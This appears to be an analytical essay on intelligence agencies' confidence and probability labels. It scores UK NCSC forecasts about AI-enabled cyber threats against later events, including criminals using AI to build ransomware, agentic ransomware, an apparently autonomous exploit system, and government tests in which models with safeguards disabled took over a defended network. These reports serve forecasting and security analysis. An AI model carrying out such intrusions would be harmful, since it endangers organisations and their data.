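| August 2021 | One agency, later identified as the FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| February 2023 | Department of Energy, previously undecided | Laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA, previously undecided | Laboratory | Low |

The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the news about the Department of Energy, called a laboratory leak the "most likely" origin in its headline and mentioned the low confidence only in the article. Two days later Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, told Fox News that his agency had long thought a laboratory incident most likely, and he gave no confidence level. When the CIA changed its position in 2025, the Associated Press did put the label in its headline, writing that the agency had "low confidence in its own finding".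 The CIA meant that the evidence was poor, but the headline makes it sound as if the agency doubted its conclusion. The CIA did add that both explanations remained plausible.

People who heard the label learned that nobody had proved anything, but they did not learn the odds. "Most likely" and "more likely" have no range in the US table, and when there are only two explanations they could mean anything above 50%. If one agency put the chance of a laboratory origin at 45% and another put it at 55%, the press would report opposite conclusions, even though the estimates were only ten points apart. Two agencies on the same side could be much further apart, with one at 55% and the other at 85%. An undecided agency that moved from 50% to 55% would make headlines around the world.

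Readers also could not learn from the label why an agency had changed its view. US officials said the CIA changed its position after re-examining existing intelligence, not because of new evidence. ODNI reported in June 2023 that the FBI and the Department of Energy had reached the same conclusion for different reasons, but the public could not tell whether those reasons came from separate evidence.

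The most useful statement in the 2021 summary had no confidence label. The agencies wrote that they could not be more definite without new information about the first contact between a person and an infected animal, or about whether a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus before the outbreak. They thought they would probably need China's cooperation to get it. A government could therefore expect to learn little by waiting, even though the evidence was weak.

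Nobody can yet say which agencies were right about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. The agencies' low-confidence labels look sound, and their main fault was leaving out probabilities.

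### What famous cases can show

The Iraq case shows that several agencies can agree, with high confidence, on something false. But famous cases like this one cannot show how often high-confidence judgements are wrong, because they became famous largely through failure and controversy.

Famous cases can make high-confidence judgements look less reliable than they are. Suppose the agencies make 1,000 high-confidence judgements and 950 prove right. If one in five of the wrong ones becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the right ones, the public will remember ten failures and nine or ten successes. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think high-confidence judgements were right about half the time, when the real rate was 95%.

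Even within one case, the rate depends on whether the scorer counts entries or claims. The Iraq list has four high-confidence entries, but the first covers four separate programmes and the third covers three kinds of weapon. The conditional forecast about nuclear material can't be scored either way.

The inquiries are also selective. The WMD Commission was set up because the Iraq judgements were wrong, and its members admitted that hindsight is an "occupational hazard" of such work. CIA officers said that the agency held no internal review of the 2017 assessment at the time because the subject was too politically sensitive. A later review found that a judgement that may well have been right had relied on a single report, left out contrary evidence and been made in too little time. Similar faults may be common in estimates that nobody investigates, so finding them after a failure does not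 prove that they caused it. To test whether such faults lead to wrong judgements, researchers would have to draw judgements at random from an agency's files, grade the evidence behind each without knowing the outcome, and only then check which proved true.

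## How have judgements about AI threats held up so far?

Outsiders cannot take a random sample of the judgements in an agency's files, but they can score the forecasts it has published. Three UK assessments of AI threats suit this well, because they use the probability yardstick and most of their deadlines have passed or soon will. The earliest, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, came out on 25 October 2023 with a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, which the UK government (2023) said did not represent its policy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the other two in January 2024 and May 2025.

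The tables below cover 18 judgements about what AI will do for attackers. "True" means that the outcome judged more likely occurred, so an "unlikely" judgement is true if the event did not happen by the deadline. A single verdict does not prove that the probability was right, since an event with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten.

### October 2023: generative AI to 2025

| Judgement | Term and range | Deadline | Verdict |
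|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will let less sophisticated attackers do what they could not do before | Almost certainly, 95–100% | None stated | True |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely, 25–35% | "By 2025" | True (it did not) |
| The need for physical supplies will hinder sophisticated physical attacks that use generative AI | Almost certainly, 95–100% | To 2025 | Too vague |
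| Criminals will use generative AI to create novel malware | "Less likely", which is not a yardstick term | To 2025 | Too vague |
| Threats that nobody has anticipated will emerge | Almost certainly, 95–100% | None stated | Too vague |

One case, which Anthropic made public in August 2025, is enough to confirm the judgement about less sophisticated attackers. Someone who could not build working malware without AI had used Claude to make and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The judgement about hacking also held. Google reported that at the end of 2025 attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. Even in the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people did 10 to 20% of the work.

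The malware judgement is hard to check because it lacks an estimative term. In late 2025 Google identified the first malicious programs that call a language model while they run, to write new scripts and disguise their own code, but described them as "still nascent". This may or may not contradict "less likely", because the drafters did not say less likely than what. They also did not list the threats they had anticipated, so nobody can identify an unanticipated one. Any difficulty in buying materials, however small, would count as a hindrance.

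### January 2024: the next two years

In the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the deadlines vary from sentence to sentence.

| Judgement | Term and range | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certainly, 95–100% | Two years | True |
| Better access through AI will contribute to the global ransomware threat | Likely, 55–75% | Two years | True |
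| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely, 25–35% | "Before 2025" | True (none reported) |
| Only attackers who are already capable will get help with malware, software flaws and moving through networks | Highly likely, 80–90% | "In the near term" | False |
| Criminal and commercial markets will make better AI-enabled tools available to criminals and states | Almost certainly, 95–100% | "2025 and beyond" | True |

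Official counts of attacks do little to settle the judgement about volume and impact. The NCSC had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents by its 2025 annual review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'*, and Jarnecki (2025) noted that the "highly significant" ones had risen by 50% in a year. Neither figure shows how many involved AI. But the judgement required only that AI add some attacks, and Anthropic's August 2025 report describes another case that meets this test, in which a criminal the company called sophisticated used AI to steal data from 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

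These thefts also support the ransomware judgement, if demanding a ransom for stolen data counts as ransomware. The NCSC's press release about the assessment dropped the word "likely" and said that better access "will contribute" to the threat, so anyone scoring the press release would have to treat a 65% forecast as a certainty.

The lack of reports that states used AI in advanced ways in 2024 does not show that none did, because a state that did so would have tried to hide it.

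The one false judgement, that AI's help would be limited to already capable attackers in "the near term", is also the most open to argument. Anthropic reported 19 months after the assessment that AI had supplied the skill a ransomware seller lacked. The NCSC could reply that 19 months is no longer "the near term", but its assessment already contradicted itself. A table there gives novices "moderate uplift (from low base)" from AI in making malware and attack code, but gives organised crime groups only "minimal uplift". If the table was right, the judgement was wrong from the start.

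The NCSC also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and asked readers to keep that assumption under review. Its glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with "transformative impact on society", which is loose enough that an agency could blame almost any failed forecast on a breakthrough.

### May 2025: from now to 2027

According to Tech Monitor, a minister introduced the next assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, by saying the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

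| Judgement | Term and range | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of intrusions more effective, and threats more frequent and intense | Almost certainly, 95–100% | To 2027 | True, except that intensity is unclear |
| AI tools will give a wider range of attackers the means to break in | Highly likely, 80–90% | To 2027 | True |
| Attackers will exploit AI systems connected to company networks | Almost certainly, 95–100% | None stated | True |
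| AI will raise the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating novel ones | Highly likely, 80–90% | To 2027 | Open |
| AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certainly, 95–100% | By 2027 | Open |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed | Unlikely, 25–35% | To 2027 | Open |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | By 2027 | Too vague |
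| Technical surprise | Likely, 55–75% | None stated | Too vague |

The evidence on how often AI-assisted attacks happen is recent. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the centre received more reports of such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Victims learning what to look for may explain part of that jump, but probably not all of it.

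Intensity is harder to judge. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, down from 204 in the previous review. The centre's head had called the number "fairly steady" earlier in 2026, so the way of counting may have changed. The period also ended before the autumn rise.

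The spread of tools is easier to see. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running automated attack frameworks. The frameworks began as legitimate tools for testing a company's defences, so some operators may be harmless. But the NCSC says organisations in several sectors have reported attacks with them, often using cheap open models. The judgement about AI systems came true in July 2026, when an attacker broke in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

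So far AI has sped up old methods. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". That supports the judgement about existing methods, but one novel method before the deadline could undermine it. The judgement about speed is also still open, because the gap between disclosure and exploitation was already down to days in 2025 and was still four days in a large AI-assisted campaign in August 2026 against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

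An early count of verdicts will overrepresent correct forecasts that something will happen, such as "AI will help attackers", because these can be confirmed well before their deadline. A forecast that something will not happen can be confirmed only after the deadline has passed.

### Fully automated attacks, "unlikely to 2027"

The most informative forecast in the 2025 paper is in the body of the text rather than among the key judgements. The NCSC wrote there that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027. Three later events are relevant to this forecast.

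In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent broke in, stole passwords, locked a database and demanded payment. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* reports that the agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds. The agent never saved the key, so paying would not have recovered the files. According to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*, Sysdig's Michael Clark later said that a person had chosen the target and set up the servers, and that the database passwords came from an earlier break-in by people.

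In November Google reported a system it called exploit_agent, found on an exposed server. When a software maker publishes a fix, the system compares the old and new code, works out the flaw, writes an attack and launches it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyber attack that AI ran without a person at any stage. The server also held stolen data, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that an attack written by the system had obtained it.

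On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models designed experiments, built their own tools and devised new techniques, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

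Whether any of this contradicts the forecast depends on what "end-to-end" and "advanced" mean, and the NCSC defined neither.

| Meaning of the forecast | Closest case | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries out the whole break-in, but a person may choose the target, and simple methods count | JadePuffer | Yes |
| No person takes part at any stage, and simple methods count | exploit_agent | Yes, if Google is right |
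| No person takes part, and the attack uses new methods or beats strong defences | None reported outside a test | No |

The last meaning fits the wording best, since "advanced" would otherwise add nothing. Read that way, the forecast has held up so far. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer describes the flaws that AI-run attacks find as "low sophistication and well understood". He works for the agency that made the forecast, but Clark and Hultquist, who do not, have said much the same about the methods.

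The verdict would probably be different without the word "advanced". In 2023 the UK government forecast only that AI was unlikely to "fully automate computer hacking". If the NCSC had kept that wording in 2025 and moved the date to 2027, exploit_agent would come close to proving the forecast wrong.

It is also unclear what "the development of" such attacks covers. If it includes building the ability in a laboratory, AISI's test comes close, although the testers chose the target and gave the models their goal. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The late-November attack on the Department for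 Work and Pensions does not yet settle the question either. Ministers think AI tools were involved, but this is not a completed forensic finding, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

It is also unclear when the forecast expires. "To 2027" could mean until the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away, or until the end. The NCSC's press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, refers to "the next two years", which would end in May 2027. The forecast has a good chance of holding until the start of 2027. If it runs to the end of that year, 30% now looks too low given AISI's result.

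The assessment's next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," adds to the problem because it has no estimative term. Taken literally, it means there is no chance of full automation, although the NCSC had just put the chance at about 30%.

The same paper did warn that "technical surprise is likely". This is nearly worthless as a forecast, because almost any new model could count as a surprise. It works better as a statement of confidence, a caution to readers that the subject may change faster than the analysts expect. But the warning covers the whole paper, when it belonged beside the judgement about full automation. A surprise could overturn that judgement but would hardly affect the judgement that AI will help attackers.

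### Adding up the scores

Brier scores, where lower is better, can be calculated from the midpoint of each yardstick range. "Unlikely" then means 30%, which scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. "Almost certain" means 97.5%, which scores about 0.0006 if the event happens and about 0.95 if it does not.

Ten of the 18 judgements have a verdict of true or false.

| Settled judgements | Number | Average Brier score |
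|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 5 | 0.0006 |
| All others | 5 | 0.21 |
| Total | 10 | 0.105 |

The overall score beats the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but mostly because half of the judgements were easy. Any informed reader in 2023 or 2024 would also have called them almost certain, such as the claim that criminals would benefit from AI. On the other five judgements, the drafters did only slightly better than 0.25, and that small lead depends on one disputed verdict. Without the false judgement from 2024, the other four average 0.08.

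An agency could benefit from this unintentionally. If it published 19 safe "almost certain" judgements that came true and one false alarm with the same label, its average score would be 0.048. That is better than the 0.074 of the Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied, even though the agency was badly wrong in the only judgement that told readers something new. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 paper contain "almost certainly". One of the five is that insufficient cyber security will give attackers more opportunity, which is true almost by definition.

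The forecast about full automation will matter more than all five safe ones. The average score for the judgements that are not "almost certain" will be 0.19 if it holds and 0.26, worse than a coin toss, if it fails. A failure would not show that the drafters were careless, because the three papers each contain one "unlikely" judgement about advanced or automated uses of AI. If each of those events had an independent 30% chance of happening, there was a 66% chance that at least one would.

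Anyone repeating this exercise should score the original assessments, because officials and others change the likelihood terms when they retell them. The NCSC wrote in its 2025 paper that "there is a risk" that developers will put speed before security, but in the press release that they "almost certainly" will. A forecast from a June 2026 speech became weaker instead. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the NCSC's head as calling it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028, but RUSI, the think tank that hosted the speech, gives the term as "likely" in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

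### No confidence ratings to check

The 2025 paper includes the probability yardstick, but neither it nor the two earlier papers give an Analytical Confidence Rating for any judgement. The classified version may have had them. Readers of the published version cannot check whether the NCSC was more often right when it was more confident, or whether it had doubts about the forecast on full automation beyond the general warning about surprise.

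Readers can still compare successive papers to see how stable the judgements were. The central claim, that AI helps attackers, hardly changed. It was "almost certain" in 2024 and 2025. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest annual review, rates it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. The lower rating is odd, since the evidence had grown.

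The NCSC's view of how AI would help attackers changed a great deal. In January 2024 it wrote that AI would "primarily" help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), and that finding and exploiting software flaws would continue to rely on human expertise. Fifteen months later it judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from using AI to find and exploit such flaws. A low confidence rating on the 2024 ranking of uses would have been accurate and useful, especially to a company choosing whether to spend on staff training or faster security fixes.

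The broad claims that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, faster and more common have held up best, and the claims about who would be able to use AI, and for what, have held up worst. Forecasts that something would not happen soon have held up so far, though the most important one is still undecided. These findings rest on ten settled judgements from three papers by one government, and the judgements are not independent because most of them depend on how quickly AI improved. Nearly all concern cyber attacks, so they provide almost no evidence of how well the same government forecasts biological weapons or election interference.

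The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the centre's projections to 2028. In its annual report, the centre also says AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is easier to score than most of the earlier ones because it includes a date, a type of attack and a type of victim, although investigators will still have to establish that the malware used AI.

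## Do readers understand the labels, and what would improve them?

The NCSC's forecast about ransomware by 2028 helps a power company only if its managers read "highly likely" as the drafters meant it. Readers have misunderstood such phrases before, with serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the general who wrote the report expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds.

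### Words that people read differently

When analysts choose their own words, they use the official terms inconsistently and do not use some of them at all. In *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami (2018) showed 26 analysts from one UK intelligence organisation eleven circles, ranging from all grey to all black, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. They used 145 different phrases, and used "possible" for chances from 10 to 60%. None of them used "realistic possibility" or "roughly even chance", the UK and US terms for the middle of the scale. The sample is small, but an earlier study of 119 CIA analysts, which Dhami describes, found 170 phrases.

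People often misinterpret the official terms when they read them without a table defining them. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group. Each link carried a term, mostly from the UK yardstick, and the participants estimated how likely each person was to belong to the group.

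| Term | Range in the UK or US table | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 10% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 60% |
| Roughly even chance (US term) | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | about 55–75% | 70% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 95% |

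Readers understood most of the terms well but badly misread two. The median reader thought a "remote chance" was three times as likely as something "highly unlikely", although the yardstick ranks it as less likely. The median reader also took "realistic possibility" to mean more likely than not, when it is supposed to mean slightly less likely than not. The participants were working in a second language, which may explain some of these errors, though UK and Canadian analysts also overestimated "remote chance" in an earlier experiment.

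The same study tested whether pictures worked better than words. On two other charts, darker or thicker lines stood for higher probabilities. The researchers scored how closely each person's estimates rose in step with the intended probabilities, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. When the same link appeared twice on a chart, people gave the same estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. The gap between words and darkness was not statistically significant on either measure, and these results give agencies no reason to switch to shaded lines. The study did not include a version with numbers.

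Other experiments included numbers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared four ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms to 924 online participants. Readers came closest to the intended meaning when the range stood in brackets beside the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The measure of agreement marked readers down for giving a narrower range than the official one, even if it lay entirely inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, removed that penalty and reached the same conclusion. They also describe an experiment in which 1,202 online participants read an assessment with NATO's terms alone, the terms with ranges, or the ranges alone. Both versions with numbers produced significantly better agreement with NATO's standard than the terms alone.

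Agencies that want to keep verbal labels could choose them based on how people already interpret the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built lists of terms this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Readers understood these lists better than the ones that the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence were using.

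### A label that shifts the odds

A reader who learns that "likely" comes with low confidence should keep the same best estimate and put a wider range around it. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether people do this in two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. The confidence label shifted people's estimates more than it changed the width of their ranges, and analysts made this mistake as consistently as the other participants.

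Readers therefore adjust the probability to reflect the confidence label, and this can lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example of the banks, a defence costing £650,000 was worth buying at any probability above 65%. If Ruth reports 70% with low confidence and her director takes that to mean something like 55%, the bank will skip a defence it should buy today.

The confusion between confidence and likelihood is decades old and appears in the agencies' own work. In 1984 a US committee on Soviet weapons produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched words for likelihood to ranges of probability, according to the 2019 paper that ODNI released. The paper also quotes an analyst who suspected that the agencies were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

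Irwin and Mandel also found that many people lack a stable idea of what the likelihood terms mean. They asked participants for their best estimate of the probability meant by "likely" and by "unlikely" and, after other tasks, for the lowest and highest probabilities each word could mean. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants contradicted themselves.

Duke ran three experiments, with 275, 796 and 510 participants, about whether to approve or delay military operations overseas. Some versions included a numerical range that changed with the analyst's confidence. The ranges improved participants' understanding of the probability, but participants still misread the confidence level and did not use it properly in their decisions. Only an explanation of why the analyst was uncertain helped with this. In the third experiment, it brought participants' approval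 of an operation closer into line with the confidence level.

### Would numbers promise too much?

In 2007 the National Intelligence Council defended using words instead of numbers, writing that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who spent three decades in US intelligence and wrote a leading textbook on it, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than by reflecting greater conviction.

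If the difference is only conviction, rounding an analyst's numbers should not make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions all had yes-or-no answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its probability band and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bands, for example, forecasts of 70% and 99% both became 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

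| Forecasters | Seven bands (ICD 203 terms) | Three bands ("high", "moderate", "low") | Two bands ("we judge") |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding to the ICD 203 terms reduced accuracy, but only very slightly for almost everyone. The loss from rounding to three bands was much more serious. The researchers tested three bands because many reports give a confidence level where they should give a probability, as the 2017 assessment of Russian interference did. The result is a strong argument against replacing probabilities with confidence levels, but not against giving both.

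These results also help answer Lowenthal's question. On the average question, forecasters could distinguish about six levels of probability, so the difference between 60 and 70% was often little more than a feeling. The average superforecaster could distinguish about eleven. Practice and an hour's training predicted who could make fine distinctions, but education and numeracy scores did not, so disliking mathematics is not a good reason for analysts to avoid making them.

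The data also count against Dhami's suggestion that every term should cover an equal share of the scale. Seven equal bands worsened the superforecasters' scores by 40.4% on average, compared with 6.1% for the ICD 203 bands. The ICD 203 bands are narrower at the ends of the scale, where rare and nearly certain events need the finest distinctions.

The study's participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results cannot show how much precision a judgement about AI in 2030 would support. The study also assumed that readers take a term to mean the middle of its range, which favours verbal terms. Misreading a term can reduce accuracy much more than rounding a probability. Suppose an event has a 2.5% chance of happening. An analyst who says 2.5% can expect a Brier score of 0.024. A reader who hears "remote chance" and thinks of 30%, like the median participant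 in the Dutch study, can expect 0.10, which is four times worse.

In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that decision-makers became more cautious when they received numerical probabilities, although agencies had feared that numbers would make readers too trusting. Numbers did increase overconfidence among people who had to estimate the probabilities themselves. The risk is therefore mainly for analysts, and Friedman found that even a two-minute warning helps them a little.

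One result does support the agencies. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment with about 2,300 people. Among those who read about a present-day statistic, people given a numerical range felt no more uncertain (3.70) than people given a figure with no stated uncertainty (3.72). A verbal statement of uncertainty raised the rating to 4.54. Readers can evidently see "between 40 and 60%" and still feel that the figure is precise. The remedy is to keep the number and also explain the uncertainty in words, since leaving out the number would bring back the problems with "remote chance".

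Probability words can also give advice that the analyst did not intend. An official who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may take it as advice to do nothing. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than any recommendation.

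Analysts also avoid numbers because they worry that managers will use them to evaluate their work, according to an account of a Canadian intelligence unit that Dhami cites. The fear is understandable, since anyone can check a numerical estimate against what happened, but that is also the best reason for readers to ask for numbers. Irwin and Mandel found the analysts about evenly split between words and numbers, although most considered numbers more informative.

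### Keep, rebuild, replace or leave alone

The 2019 paper that ODNI released offers US agencies four options: reinforce confidence levels with better guidance, refine the concept, replace it, or do nothing.

The experiments suggest that the labels distort readers' estimates of probability, so leaving them unchanged would do harm. Doing nothing would be reasonable if the labels were merely uninformative.

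Better guidance would make it easier to compare labels from different agencies, such as those on the origin of COVID-19. The paper doubts that this is enough, because better guidance assumes that the underlying concept is sound, and "indications suggest" that the concept is the problem. Guidance for writers also doesn't help readers who take "low confidence" to mean "less likely". The paper sensibly adds the condition that agencies test any new guidance, in a trial that allows for failure, before adopting it.

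The most developed plan for refining the labels is to rate separately the three properties that Friedman and Zeckhauser identified: the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the estimate could move. Untrained people could tell these properties apart in an experiment. However, with three "high" or "low" ratings per judgement, readers could mistakenly adjust the probability in response to each one.

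Jeremy Levin, who has worked in intelligence for 30 years, argues that confidence labels should describe only the process behind a judgement (*Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, 2025). Analysts would score themselves from 0 to 4 on six points, such as how much time they had, how varied the team was and whether they examined alternatives. It is honest and useful to tell a minister that one analyst wrote an assessment in an afternoon, but process is a poor guide to how stable an estimate is. For example, one person with a calendar could predict when a software company will release its monthly fixes as well as a large team could.

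Levin moves the quality of the evidence into a separate measure that he calls certainty. Analysts draw a map of the reasons, objections and rebuttals for a judgement, then score each for strength from 1 to 10. They combine the scores with this formula:

> certainty = 50% + ½ × (supporting reasons − objections)

Reasons and objections are each scored as a percentage of the highest possible score, and rebuttals reduce the objections' score. In his example, the reasons score 64%. The objections score 54 out of 70, but rebuttals take off 42, which leaves 12 out of 70, or 17%. Adding half the difference between the two percentages, 23.5 points, to 50% gives a certainty of 73.5%.

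The map is good for getting colleagues to show where they disagree, but the arithmetic is unreliable. A judgement with one supporting reason of strength 9 and no objections gets a certainty of 95%. If the analyst finds a second reason of strength 5, the average falls to 70% and the certainty to 85%, so extra support makes the judgement look weaker. The formula also starts every question at 50%, however rare the event. Levin acknowledges that the scores are subjective and that his sample maps are contrived, and he offers no comparison with outcomes.

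Replacing the label with an explanation has the most experimental support, because Duke's third experiment shows that an explanation can succeed where the label fails. ICD 203 and the UK guidance already ask analysts to explain their uncertainty, so an agency would only have to drop the one-word label from its published judgements. It could still record the label in its own files so that researchers could test it.

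An agency could test this cheaply by sending the same judgement to two randomly chosen groups of officials, with a label for one group and an explanation for the other. It would then ask both groups what probability they took the judgement to mean and whether they would act or wait.

### One judgement, rewritten

The NCSC's 2025 forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 is a good one to rewrite, because readers could interpret its wording differently and disagree about whether it came true. The numbers in this version are invented to illustrate the format.

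> We estimate a 40% chance that by 31 December 2027 an AI system will break into a real organisation's network through a software flaw that had no fix at the time, and steal or lock data there, with no person acting after the launch of the attack. We expect this estimate to stay between 25 and 55% over the next six months. Our evidence is weakest on whether laboratory results carry over to real networks. AI models have taken control of a well-protected test network, but nobody was defending it. Repeating that test with a security team on duty would give us the most useful new evidence. We would raise the estimate to 55% if the models still won most of the runs, and lower it to 25% if the team usually stopped them. We think these results are equally likely. We will score this judgement on 30 June 2028, using what government agencies, or at least two security companies that investigated separately,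 have published by then.

The two possible new estimates average 40%, as they must if the results are equally likely. "A flaw that had no fix" replaces "advanced", and "no person acting after the launch" replaces "end-to-end", so a person may still choose the target. The six months between the deadline and the scoring date give investigators time to finish. The forecast will score 0.36 if such an attack happens and 0.16 if it does not. Careful wording cannot prevent an unreported attack from counting as no attack.

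Some parts of this format have better support than others.

| Part | Support from experiments | Only reasonable so far |
|---|---|---|
| A probability as a number | Readers understood NATO's terms better with numbers, and rounding lost some accuracy | That numbers add as much to forecasts a year or more ahead |
| A range | Ranges helped Duke's participants to understand the probability, but not the confidence | That readers will take the range as a sign of how far the estimate may move |
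| The weakest link | Duke's participants used confidence better when they knew why the analyst was uncertain | That this also works for AI threats |
| What would move the estimate | Officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey were keener to wait when an estimate could change | That it helps to say by how much |
| A date for scoring | None | That analysts and readers will learn from the scores |

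The case for a scoring date rests on logic, since nobody can score a forecast that has no end date. The rewritten judgement is many times longer than the NCSC's sentence, and none of these experiments tested whether a busy minister would read all of it. An agency could put the first sentence of the rewritten judgement in its summary, with the range in brackets after the 40%, and put the rest on the page where the minister's staff will look for the reasoning.
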